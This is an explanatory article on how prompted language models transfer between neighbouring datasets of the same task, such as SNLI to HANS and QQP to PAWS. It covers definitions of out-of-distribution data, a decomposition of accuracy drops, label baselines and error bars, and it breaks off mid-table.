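# How prompted language models transfer between similar datasets of the same task

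## What does it mean to prompt with one dataset and test on its neighbour?

In-context learning gets a language model to do a task by putting labelled examples of the task, called demonstrations, in its prompt. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning updates them on labelled examples, often many thousands. Researchers usually take demonstrations from the training portion of an existing dataset, then score the model on other items from either the same dataset or a different dataset of the same task. Testing on a different dataset is closer to ordinary use, since a person who writes a prompt seldom has labelled examples of exactly the text the model will later process.

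### One prompt, two datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging how two pieces of text relate. The first, the premise, counts as true. The second, the hypothesis, gets the label *entailment* if it must then be true as well, *contradiction* if it cannot be true, and *neutral* if the premise leaves the matter open. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, took demonstrations from SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and tested models on HANS, whose sentences come from templates. A shortened prompt of that kind looks like this:

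```
Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
Hypothesis: There are animals outdoors.
Label: entailment

Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
Hypothesis: Some puppies are running to catch a stick.
Label: neutral

Premise: Two dogs are running through a field.
Hypothesis: The pets are sitting on a couch.
Label: contradiction

Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.
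Label:
```

The three dog examples come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote SNLI (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). The last pair comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced HANS. In this prompt, SNLI is the source dataset and HANS is the test set. Real prompts are longer. Honda and Oka used eight demonstrations and repeated each experiment with four different random selections, because the choice of examples can change the score.

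The prompt breaks off after the word "Label:", and the model continues it. In Honda and Oka's formal account, the prediction is the label *y* with the highest probability given the test item *x* and the set of demonstrations *D*:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; p(y \mid x, D)$$

Swapping the source dataset changes only *D* in the formula, so any effect on accuracy must come through those few lines of text. In practice, a program often just looks for the label word in the model's output, so a model that judges the sentences correctly can still lose marks for its formatting. Honda and Oka found that two smaller open models often produced answers that were difficult to parse, so they added an instruction to end every response with "Label:" and the answer.

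HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues dropped the three-way scheme because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for their sentences. The pair above could be neutral, for example, because the doctor may have paid the actor on some other occasion, but most readers would take the premise to suggest otherwise. When they tested models trained on three labels, they counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment, and the same conversion works for a prompted model.

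The right answer for the last pair is therefore non-entailment, but every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get it wrong. A superficial cue like this, which predicts the label in some datasets but not in general, is called a shortcut.

The other main task is paraphrase detection, in which the model judges whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. Honda and Oka took their demonstrations from QQP, a collection of questions from the website Quora. One of their examples pairs "How can I be like Sheldon Cooper?" with "How do I become like Sheldon Cooper?" and is labelled yes. They tested on PAWS, where a typical item pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?" and is labelled no.

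### The datasets and how they are related

Many of the datasets in these experiments descend from one another, which matters when interpreting the scores. SNLI is the oldest of the large NLI collections. To build it, Bowman and colleagues showed crowdworkers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure for MNLI but drew the premises from ten genres, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. They criticised SNLI because its captions describe concrete visual scenes, which rarely involve reasoning about time, belief or possibility.

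Later datasets targeted models trained on SNLI and MNLI. To build ANLI, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave each worker a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a particular model would misclassify. Other people then checked that the intended label was correct. The first of three rounds used BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI, and the next two used sets of stronger models also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The test sets contain only verified items that the model in that round misclassified. ANLI was therefore initially difficult for particular models from 2019, and the first-round model scores zero on the first-round test set.

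WANLI has an even closer tie to MNLI. To build it, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found the MNLI examples on which a model's confidence varied most during training. They grouped each with four similar examples that shared its label, then had GPT-3 write new pairs on the same pattern. They discarded the half of the output on which the trained model's confidence varied least and had crowdworkers label the rest. The workers could also revise the wording, but revisions remain in only 3.54% of the labelled examples, so GPT-3 wrote nearly all of the text.

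McCoy and colleagues built HANS without crowdworkers, by filling templates with nouns and verbs. One template yields the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". They targeted three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise in any order, an unbroken run of words from the premise, or a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. For each version they wrote five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to explain why a model trained on MNLI fails on HANS.

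RTE and ContractNLI are less alike. RTE is a small dataset with two labels. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) describes it as combining a series of entailment datasets made from news and Wikipedia text. In ContractNLI (Koreeda and Manning, 2021), each premise is an entire non-disclosure agreement, and the same 17 hypotheses are used with every contract. The agreements average about 2,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), so eight demonstrations would take up about 18,000 tokens before the test item.

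Among paraphrase datasets, QQP consists of real Quora questions, and its non-paraphrases are mostly pairs of related questions. *ConvBERT* (2020) describes MRPC as sentence pairs from online news with human judgments of whether they are equivalent. Existing collections lacked pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, so Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* to supply them. Their program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence and kept the result if a language model rated it as natural enough. Swapping mostly produces non-paraphrases, so they also translated sentences into German and back to get paraphrases with reordered wording. They did this only for Wikipedia text, because the translation systems handled Quora questions badly. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed. The Wikipedia and QQP versions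 of PAWS therefore differ in how their pairs were made as well as in their text. The QQP version is also small, with only 677 pairs set aside for evaluation.

The proportions of the labels also differ. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that paraphrases make up about two thirds of MRPC's training set, while in QQP they make up about 37%. A model that always answered yes would therefore have much higher accuracy on MRPC than on QQP.

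| Dataset | Text | How the pairs arose | Labels | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | Crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 570,152 pairs | Bowman and colleagues |
| MNLI | Ten genres of written and spoken English | As for SNLI | Same three | 433,000 pairs | Williams and colleagues |
| RTE | News and Wikipedia | Merger of several entailment datasets | Entailment or not | About 5,800 pairs | *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* |
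| ANLI | Wikipedia; in round three also news, fiction, speech and how-to articles | Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fool a model | Same three as SNLI | About 169,000 pairs | Nie and colleagues |
| WANLI | GPT-3 output patterned on MNLI | Crowdworkers labelled and occasionally revised it | Same three as SNLI | 107,885 pairs | Liu and colleagues |
| ContractNLI | Non-disclosure agreements | 17 fixed hypotheses for every contract | Entailment, contradiction, not mentioned | 607 contracts | Koreeda and Manning |
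| HANS | Templates | Automatic generation | Entailment or not | 30,000 pairs | McCoy and colleagues |
| QQP | Questions on Quora | Human judgments of real question pairs | Paraphrase or not | About 400,000 pairs | Zhang and colleagues |
| MRPC | Online news | Human judgments of sentence pairs | Paraphrase or not | About 5,800 pairs | *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* |
| PAWS, QQP version | Quora questions | Word swaps, then human judgments | Paraphrase or not (31.3% yes) | 12,665 pairs | Zhang and colleagues |
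| PAWS, Wikipedia version | Wikipedia sentences | Word swaps and back-translation, then human judgments | Paraphrase or not (44.2% yes) | 65,401 pairs | Zhang and colleagues |

### Out of distribution relative to what?

Researchers describe HANS items that follow SNLI demonstrations as out of distribution (OOD). The term is older than prompting. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) formally sets out the usual definition, in which test data are OOD if they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) also defines the term relative to training data. This is reasonably clear for a fine-tuned classifier, because one can open the labelled training set and compare it with the test set.

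Either the pre-training text or the few demonstrations in the prompt could count as a prompted model's training data. Honda and Oka choose the demonstrations. They use "OOD" only for data whose distribution has shifted *adversarially* from that of the examples in the prompt.

Test items can be unfamiliar in one of these senses but not the other. HANS has been public since 2019, so the pre-training data of a later model may well include its sentences. The items would then differ from the SNLI examples in the prompt but already be in the model's training data. Yang and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot easily check this, because the developers of large models do not publish their training corpora. As workarounds, they describe testing on synthetic data or on text collected after the model's training data end.

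The sense that refers to the prompt is useful because the experimenter controls which dataset the demonstrations come from, and anyone can check this by looking at the source file. It is still slightly odd, because eight pairs about dogs and football matches are a very small sample of SNLI, and nothing in the prompt indicates that they come from a dataset with half a million more. "The distribution of the demonstrations" describes how the experimenter chose the pairs, and experiments are needed to find out what the model can infer about that distribution from eight of them.

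### Natural changes of source and challenge sets

A test dataset can differ from the source dataset because its text comes from somewhere else. Williams and colleagues included only five of MNLI's ten genres in the training set, among them telephone calls and magazine articles. They score models separately on new text from those five genres (the matched set) and on text from the other five (the mismatched set), which include fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report. The strongest model they trained on MNLI alone was almost as accurate on the mismatched set (72.1%) as on the matched set (72.3%).

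Challenge sets differ from other neighbours because they are designed to include cases where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They found 2,158 that support the shortcut of predicting entailment from word overlap and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right on about nine in ten of these pairs. In HANS it is right on exactly half the items, and a model that relies on it gets all the others wrong. PAWS tests a similar shortcut for QQP. Zhang and colleagues found about 1,000 QQP pairs with identical sets of words, of which 80% are paraphrases. In the QQP version of PAWS, where pairs generally have high word overlap, only 31.3% are paraphrases.

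Kumar and Mishra distinguish two kinds of shift, one in the inputs and one in the relation between inputs and labels. HANS shows that this distinction depends on how one describes the inputs. To a reader who understands both sentences, entailment means the same thing in HANS as in MNLI, and only the sentences are new. If one describes each pair solely by its word overlap, the relation between input and label has changed drastically. (Sometimes the makers of two datasets really did apply different criteria for the same label, which is a separate problem.)

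ANLI and WANLI do not fit clearly into either category. Their makers selected items that were hard for particular models, but no single cue explains why. Honda and Oka count ANLI's test sets as OOD even when the demonstrations come from ANLI's own training data, because the rounds and annotators differ. They also had a practical reason to pair ANLI with itself, since its premises are so much longer than those of other NLI datasets that, with SNLI demonstrations, the difference in length could have obscured the subtler difficulty they wanted to measure. A table column headed "OOD" can therefore include both test sets from an entirely different dataset and test sets from the same project as the demonstrations.

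### Measuring near and far

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) used two numerical measures of how far apart datasets are when they assembled BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one source dataset and three test datasets.

Yuan and colleagues first measure how similar the datasets' texts are. They used SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors that point in similar directions when the sentences have similar meanings. They encoded every item in each dataset, averaged the vectors, and took the cosine between the averages of two datasets, on a scale where 100 means the same direction. In sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, IMDb and SST score 84.62, and both consist of film reviews. Amazon product reviews and the tweets in SemEval score only 24.74. IMDb and SST had often been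 paired in out-of-distribution (OOD) experiments, and Yuan and colleagues object that such a test involves little distribution shift.

The second measure is how much accuracy falls when a model fine-tuned on the source dataset is tested on each candidate. T5-large, a language model from Google, was fine-tuned on Amazon reviews and scored 90.94% on Amazon, 75.16% on SST and 49.90% on SemEval.

Yuan and colleagues required the source dataset to be large and varied. For testing, they allowed at most one dataset per source of text, set aside those too similar to the source dataset, and preferred those that caused the largest drop in performance. For NLI, they chose MNLI as the source dataset and ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI as the test sets, keeping WANLI despite its similarity because it was made from MNLI. This is a sensible way to build a demanding benchmark, but an average over BOSS will overstate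 how much performance typically drops when the dataset changes, since they chose the test sets partly for causing large drops.

The two measures do not always agree. DynaSent, a sentiment dataset with adversarially written sentences, and Yelp, a collection of reviews, are close in text at 88.99, yet the Amazon-trained model scored 47.38% on the first and 89.25% on the second. The NLI figures show the same thing. For these, Yuan and colleagues compared only the premises, and used a version of SimCSE that had not itself been trained on NLI data:

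| Test dataset | Similarity of premises to MNLI | Accuracy of T5-large trained on MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 100 | 89.40 |
| WANLI | 85.23 | 63.32 |
| SNLI | 47.42 | 87.32 |
| ANLI | 16.27 | 36.19 |
| ContractNLI | 3.62 | 37.06 |

The trained model loses 26 points on WANLI and only two on SNLI, even though WANLI's text is much closer to MNLI's. The text measure is an average over premises, so it captures topic and style but not how hypotheses relate to premises, which is what makes NLI items easy or hard. A challenge set can therefore be very close to another dataset by this measure and still differ from it in every way that matters for accuracy. The QQP version of PAWS, for example, would probably be almost indistinguishable from QQP, since it consists of QQP questions with their words rearranged.

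The fall in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how similar two datasets are, because it depends on the model. When Williams and colleagues trained their strongest 2017 model on MNLI, it scored 60.7% on SNLI, more than 11 points below its score on MNLI. T5-large lost two points on the same pair, although the datasets had not changed. The fall also doesn't show why a model does badly. A model may do badly on WANLI because WANLI's items are hard for any model or because MNLI's examples were poor preparation for them. Separating these two effects requires another run with examples from the test dataset itself.

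Some researchers would call a dataset like WANLI "near-OOD" with respect to MNLI. The term comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where a system has to flag items unlike its training data and near ones are hard to flag because they resemble it. For prompting across datasets, researchers have not agreed on a threshold between near and far, either in similarity or in lost accuracy. Yang and colleagues report a consensus that the field still lacks even a standard definition of an OOD example. The looser term "neighbouring dataset" is safer. It means a dataset with the same type of task as the source dataset but different text, construction or annotators. WANLI, SNLI and ContractNLI are all neighbours of MNLI in this sense, at 85, 47 and 4 on the similarity scale.

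## How is the loss measured?

Suppose a model scores 85% on SNLI and 70% on a similar dataset, with demonstrations from SNLI both times. To work out how much of the 15-point drop comes from harder items and how much from unsuitable demonstrations, we also need the model's accuracy on the similar dataset with that dataset's own demonstrations.

### Splitting the drop

Write acc(S→T) for accuracy on test dataset T with demonstrations from source dataset S. The total drop from A to B is acc(A→A) − acc(A→B). Subtracting acc(B→B) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but groups it into two parts:

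$$
\underbrace{\text{acc}(A{\to}A)-\text{acc}(A{\to}B)}_{\text{total drop}}
=\underbrace{\text{acc}(A{\to}A)-\text{acc}(B{\to}B)}_{\text{difficulty difference}}
+\underbrace{\text{acc}(B{\to}B)-\text{acc}(A{\to}B)}_{\text{demonstration loss}}
$$

The difficulty difference compares two datasets when each has its own demonstrations. "Difficulty" is used loosely here, since it also includes the effects of wrongly labelled items and the number of labels to choose from. The demonstration loss keeps the test items fixed and changes only the demonstrations, so it is the part of the loss that someone could recover by labelling a few examples of the new text.

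Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give the same identity under other names (source drop, in-domain difference and target drop). They imagine a model that scores 90 on its source dataset and 75 on each of two others. With each test dataset's own examples, it would have scored 80 on the first and 70 on the second. The total drop is 15 both times, but the borrowed examples lowered the score by 5 points on the first dataset and raised it by 5 on the second. A negative loss, as in the second case, can be pure noise, or it can be real if the test dataset's own examples are too hard to learn from, as graduate-level problems might be for someone who has not mastered elementary mathematics.

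If a study tests every dataset against every other in both directions, the difficulty differences cancel, because the difference from A to B is the negative of the difference from B to A. The average total drop then equals the average demonstration loss. Studies of challenge sets rarely test the reverse direction, so their difficulty differences don't cancel. When Calderon and colleagues prompted models with four demonstrations from one MNLI genre and tested them on another, the difficulty difference accounted for about 80% of the variation in the total drop. This is partly because the difficulty difference is a component of the total drop. The result shows that the demonstration loss varied less than the difficulty difference, but not that it was small. Still, it makes the total drop a poor guide to how well the demonstrations transferred.

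An earlier decomposition of this kind, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), splits the fall in image classifiers' accuracy between an old and a new test set into the effect of repeated tuning on the old set, the difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. The classifier stays the same, so the distribution term includes the effects of both harder images and unsuitable training. Prompting makes these two effects easy to separate, because "retraining" on the new dataset only requires changing the examples in the prompt.

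A fourth score, acc(∅→B), is the accuracy on B with zero-shot prompting, which uses an instruction and no demonstrations. This score is needed to judge whether a demonstration loss is large. If B's own demonstrations add ten points over zero-shot prompting, a two-point loss from borrowing demonstrations leaves most of that benefit. If they add only one point, the same loss puts the borrowed demonstrations one point below zero-shot prompting.

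| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| acc(A→A) − acc(A→B) | How far will the score fall if I take my prompt to B? |
| acc(A→A) − acc(B→B) | How much harder is B, given suitable examples? |
| acc(B→B) − acc(A→B) | What would I gain by labelling examples from B? |
| acc(A→B) − acc(∅→B) | Are examples from A better than no examples? |

### A worked example from 2022

*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) reports all three scores for closed-book question answering, in which a model answers without a passage to consult. The model was code-davinci-002, a long-outdated member of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so the figures are more useful for showing the arithmetic than for judging current models. The source dataset was Natural Questions, which consists of queries people typed into Google. The test datasets were TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, and HotpotQA,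 whose questions need at least two steps of reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

| | Natural Questions → TriviaQA | Natural Questions → HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| acc(A→A) | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| acc(A→B) | 73.0 | 27.7 |
| acc(B→B) | 73.8 | 29.8 |
| Total drop | −32.5 | 12.8 |
| Difficulty difference | −33.3 | 10.7 |
| Demonstration loss | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The prompt transferred about equally well to TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Judging by the total drop alone, it would seem to have transferred very well to TriviaQA and rather badly to HotpotQA, but that difference arose because TriviaQA was much easier for this model and HotpotQA was harder.

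The drop in score between datasets can also understate the loss. Si and colleagues tested DPR-BERT, a fine-tuned system that looks up passages and extracts answers from them. Trained on Natural Questions, it scored 36.1 there and 33.1 on TriviaQA, a drop of three points. Elsewhere they list 56.8 on TriviaQA for a supervised DPR-BERT. The two systems are not identical, as the second also scores about five points higher on Natural Questions, but the comparison suggests that training on Natural Questions instead of TriviaQA lowered the TriviaQA score by perhaps 20 points.

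These subtractions are fair only if every row used the same number of demonstrations. The Natural Questions score matches the one given for 16 demonstrations. The TriviaQA score of 73.8 is close to the 73.6 in a separate table of 16-demonstration results, so it probably used 16 too. Si and colleagues don't state the number for the HotpotQA row or the two cross-dataset rows. A different number could affect the comparison, since accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.8 with eight demonstrations to 40.5 with 16 and 42.8 with 64, and these gains are each about as large as the whole HotpotQA loss. Si and colleagues also don't report how much scores varied across different samples of demonstrations, or give zero-shot scores for these datasets. It is safer to conclude only that the demonstration loss was small compared with the difference in difficulty. It is much less certain that the loss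 was really 0.8 or 2.1 rather than zero.

### Why the third score is usually missing

Si and colleagues ran a similar comparison for reading comprehension, but on HANS and PAWS they used only demonstrations from MNLI and QQP. Honda and Oka did not try demonstrations from either test set. According to Calderon and colleagues, most work on robustness reports only the total drop, partly because many benchmarks provide a test set but no training set for the new data. The total drop is also what a user sees when there are no labelled examples of the new text.

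Habit from fine-tuning also plays a part. Training a model on a challenge set would spoil the set as a test for shortcuts. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), for example, uses the 677 evaluation pairs of PAWS's QQP version and notes that the models were never updated on PAWS training examples. But a prompt needs only eight or 16 examples, and *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) puts the QQP version's training set at 11,988 pairs.

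In Honda and Oka's experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o with QQP demonstrations scored 83.65% on QQP and 65.15% on PAWS, a total drop of 18.5 points. The published scores don't show how much of that drop comes from the prompt. If PAWS demonstrations would also have given 65%, scrambled sentences are hard for the model and better examples won't help. If they would have given 80%, most of the drop comes from the prompt and a few minutes of labelling would fix it.

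HANS items are generated from templates, so a demonstration from HANS may share a template with the test item and reveal the pattern. A fair measurement of acc(B→B) would use demonstrations from templates that do not appear in the test items.

Readers can also subtract the wrong columns. Honda and Oka's SNLI and HANS scores both use SNLI demonstrations, so the difference between them is a total drop. Their ANLI scores use demonstrations from ANLI's first round, so SNLI minus first-round ANLI (90.95 − 70.67 for GPT-4o) is close to a difficulty difference, even though the columns are side by side under the same heading.

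### Labels and baselines

Raw accuracies on SNLI and HANS are not directly comparable, because random guessing scores 33.3% with SNLI's three equally common labels and 50% with HANS's two. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small open model, scored 59.55% on SNLI and 74.65% on HANS, a challenge set, with SNLI demonstrations. Rescaling both scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100 gives 39 and 49, which reduces the gain from 15 points to 10. This correction is rough because errors are not random guesses. For example, a model that confuses neutral with contradiction loses accuracy on SNLI but not on HANS, which combines those two labels into one.

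It is better to give both datasets the same labels before scoring. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) removed MNLI's neutral items, leaving only entailment and contradiction. Merging neutral with contradiction instead gave very similar results in the same paper, but it makes about two thirds of the items non-entailment, so a model that always gives that answer scores about 67% on MNLI, compared with 50% on HANS.

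Label words can also inflate the demonstration loss, even though the test items stay the same. SNLI demonstrations use three labels and HANS demonstrations use two, so part of any difference between them may come from the answer format. Relabelling the SNLI demonstrations as entailment or non-entailment would remove this effect.

The majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label, is often a more informative comparison than chance. On the QQP version of PAWS, always answering no would score about 69%. GPT-4o's 65.15% is below that, unless the test sample had an unusual mix of labels. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* gives 32.2% for a fine-tuned BERT on PAWS, almost exactly what always answering yes would score. Without the baseline, a reader would see only low accuracy and miss this more specific failure. Mosbach and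 colleagues mark the baseline on their plots. Most of the Meta OPT models they prompted for QQP fell below it on QQP itself, so a drop from that accuracy means little.

The mix of labels among the demonstrations also needs to be controlled. About one in seven random draws of eight QQP pairs contains at most one paraphrase. Paraphrases are the majority in MRPC but not in QQP, so switching between the two sources changes the label mix as well as the text. A model that favours the label it has seen most often will respond to both changes. Mosbach and colleagues drew equal numbers of examples for each label, and Calderon and colleagues built their benchmark so that each classification task has the same label mix in every domain.

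### Wording, choice and order of demonstrations

The prompt wording has to be the same for every dataset in a comparison, and the comparison has to be repeated with other wordings, because a phrasing may happen to suit one dataset. For NLI, Mosbach and colleagues combined ten samples of demonstrations with three wordings, which gave 30 runs per setting. The number of demonstrations can also reverse the result. In a small test by Si and colleagues, accuracy was higher on PAWS than on QQP with four demonstrations but lower with 16.

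The effects of demonstration choice and order are hard to separate because a new random sample is normally also in a new random order. To separate them, *Order Matters* (2025) gives every set of demonstrations a default order, grouped by label and alphabetical within each label. Applying the same shuffle to different sets then shows the effect of choice, and applying different shuffles to one set shows the effect of order. Measuring the demonstration loss always involves changing the examples, so comparing a single pair of prompts cannot show whether SNLI examples are worse in general or only the eight in the prompt are. Telling these apart requires averaging over many sets from each dataset.

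Honda and Oka used four random seeds, which is fairly few. For Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the standard deviation across seeds on PAWS was 4.98 points. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the average, and with only four values, the 95% interval extends about eight points either way. The seeds also selected the test items, so the standard deviation also includes variation from the choice of items.

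### Small test samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 80% on 500 items:

$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{500}}\approx 0.018,\qquad 95\%\text{ interval}\approx 80\%\pm 3.5\text{ points}
$$

A total drop compares accuracies on two separate sets of items, so its uncertainty includes the sampling error of both. When both accuracies are near 80%, the interval around their difference is about ±5 points. The same applies to the difficulty difference.

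The demonstration loss can be measured more precisely because both runs use the same items. Miller recommends taking the difference item by item, so that questions that are easy or hard under both prompts cancel out. Suppose a model gets 81% with the test dataset's own demonstrations and 79% with borrowed ones, and exactly one of the two runs is right on 10% of the items. Taking the difference item by item then narrows the interval on 500 items from about ±5 points to about ±2.8. That is still too wide to confirm a two-point loss, since it would take nearly 1,000 items for the interval just to exclude zero. At the same rate of disagreement, a loss of 0.8 points like the one on TriviaQA would need about 6,000.

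*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated runs on the same items reduces only the prediction noise. When a dataset is small, samples drawn with different seeds also overlap. Any two samples of 500 from the 677 PAWS evaluation pairs share at least 323 pairs, so their results agree more than results from fresh items would.

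All these formulas assume that items are independent, which is often false for NLI datasets. ContractNLI has 17 questions about each contract, and HANS has 1,000 items from each of 30 templates. For DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In the extreme case where a model gets each HANS template entirely right or entirely wrong, the 30,000 items carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. An accuracy of 80% then has a standard error of about seven points as an estimate of accuracy on new templates.

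Published error bars, where they exist, are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. In large tables, some differences will also look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correction for the 36 possible pairings. Honda and Oka's comparison of five models on eight OOD test sets yields 40 drops per prompting method, so a few isolated surprises would not be unusual.

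## How much accuracy do prompted models lose on a neighbouring dataset?

GPT-4o scores 91% on SNLI and 88% on HANS with eight SNLI demonstrations in the prompt. It scores 84% on QQP and 65% on PAWS with eight QQP demonstrations. Most models that researchers have tested this way show a similar but less clear contrast. Losses on inference depend heavily on the model and the test set, while losses from QQP to PAWS are usually large. All of these losses combine the difficulty of the new items with any harm from using another dataset's demonstrations.

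### Results for five models

Honda and Oka tested three closed models (the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two smaller open models (Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-8B). Each score is an average over four runs with up to 500 items per run.

The evaluation included three more inference test sets besides HANS, ANLI and PAWS. NAN contains negation in constructions that ordinary NLI datasets seldom include. PISP contains only pairs in which the hypothesis has wording that tends to go with one label, but the correct label is different. ST (stress tests) targets several cues, including word overlap, negation and sentence length.

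The table gives accuracy (%) with plain demonstrations, which consist of an input and its label. Adding written explanations to the demonstrations raises most of the scores on the challenge sets.

| Test dataset | Demonstrations from | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.95 | 89.80 | 87.15 | 85.45 | 59.55 |
| HANS | SNLI | 88.05 | 86.85 | 73.05 | 80.95 | 74.65 |
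| NAN | SNLI | 75.97 | 75.39 | 74.32 | 74.22 | 64.73 |
| PISP | SNLI | 77.90 | 80.66 | 72.91 | 71.63 | 62.74 |
| ST | SNLI | 78.25 | 84.30 | 80.45 | 74.30 | 66.00 |
| ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 1 | 70.67 | 74.04 | 69.23 | 70.29 | 55.87 |
| ANLI, round 2 | ANLI, round 1 | 61.05 | 64.48 | 61.74 | 60.29 | 49.09 |
| ANLI, round 3 | ANLI, round 1 | 61.58 | 64.08 | 59.54 | 61.25 | 49.87 |
| QQP | QQP | 83.65 | 83.00 | 81.05 | 81.10 | 74.25 |
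| PAWS | QQP | 65.15 | 65.20 | 58.10 | 69.45 | 48.55 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is a special case on inference. The other four models each lose between 8 and 12 points on average across HANS, NAN, PISP and the stress tests (ST), but their largest losses are on different datasets. GPT-4o loses only 2.9 points on HANS, but 15 on NAN and 12.7 on the stress tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash loses 14.1 points on HANS and 6.7 on the stress tests. Which of these two models looks more robust therefore depends on whether a study uses HANS or the stress tests.

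With just four runs, GPT-4o's drop on HANS is weak evidence of any loss, since it is about twice its standard error. But the drop looks smaller than it is because HANS has only two labels, so guessing scores higher there than on SNLI. When accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, GPT-4o falls from 86 on SNLI to 76 on HANS.

The ANLI rows use demonstrations from ANLI's first round instead of SNLI because ANLI's premises are so long. The total drops in these rows are measured from round one. All five models lose 7 to 10 points on round two and 6 to 10 on round three, probably because the items are harder. Workers in those rounds had to write items that stronger models got wrong. In a single run with 32 demonstrations, GPT-4o scored 70.0, 60.1 and 63.2 on the three rounds, close to its scores with eight.

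All five models lose accuracy from QQP to PAWS. The average drop is 19 points, and the drops range from 11.7 for Phi-4 to 25.7 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. QQP and PAWS have the same two labels, so the number of labels can't explain the drops. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since even the smallest drop, Phi-4's, is more than four times its standard error. Always answering no would score 69% on PAWS, and only Phi-4 reaches that score.

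### How HANS and PAWS defeat word overlap

Word overlap predicts QQP labels quite well. One measure of overlap is the number of distinct words two questions share divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. The two Sheldon Cooper questions quoted earlier share five words out of nine, an overlap of 0.56, and their label is yes. In another pair from Honda and Oka's prompts, "What is the National nanotechnology initiative?" and "What is the lead time for SSN4EGS411 board?" share three words out of eleven, an overlap of 0.27, and their label is no. A rule that answers yes whenever the overlap exceeds 0.5 gets both pairs right.

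Here is an invented pair in the style of PAWS:

- How do I move photos from my phone to my laptop?
- How do I move photos from my laptop to my phone?

The overlap is now 1.0, so the rule predicts yes with even more confidence than for the Sheldon Cooper questions, and it is wrong. Reversing the rule would not help, because "Which is harder to learn, French or German?" still means the same after "French" and "German" trade places, and its overlap is also 1.0. Whether a swap changes the meaning depends on the roles of the swapped words, so a model has to identify those roles. "Phone" and "laptop" are the start and end of a transfer, whereas "French" and "German" are two options in a list. A method that ignores word order can't detect this difference, because the two questions in each pair contain the same words.

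In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but the premise can contain other words. The invented examples below show how each of the three versions of the shortcut can give a right or wrong answer for the same hypothesis.

| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Hypothesis | Premise that entails it | Premise that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The judge thanked the pilot. | The pilot was thanked by the judge. | The pilot thanked the judge. |
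| An unbroken run of words | The judge knew the nurse. | The judge knew the nurse and the pilot. | The judge knew the nurse left. |
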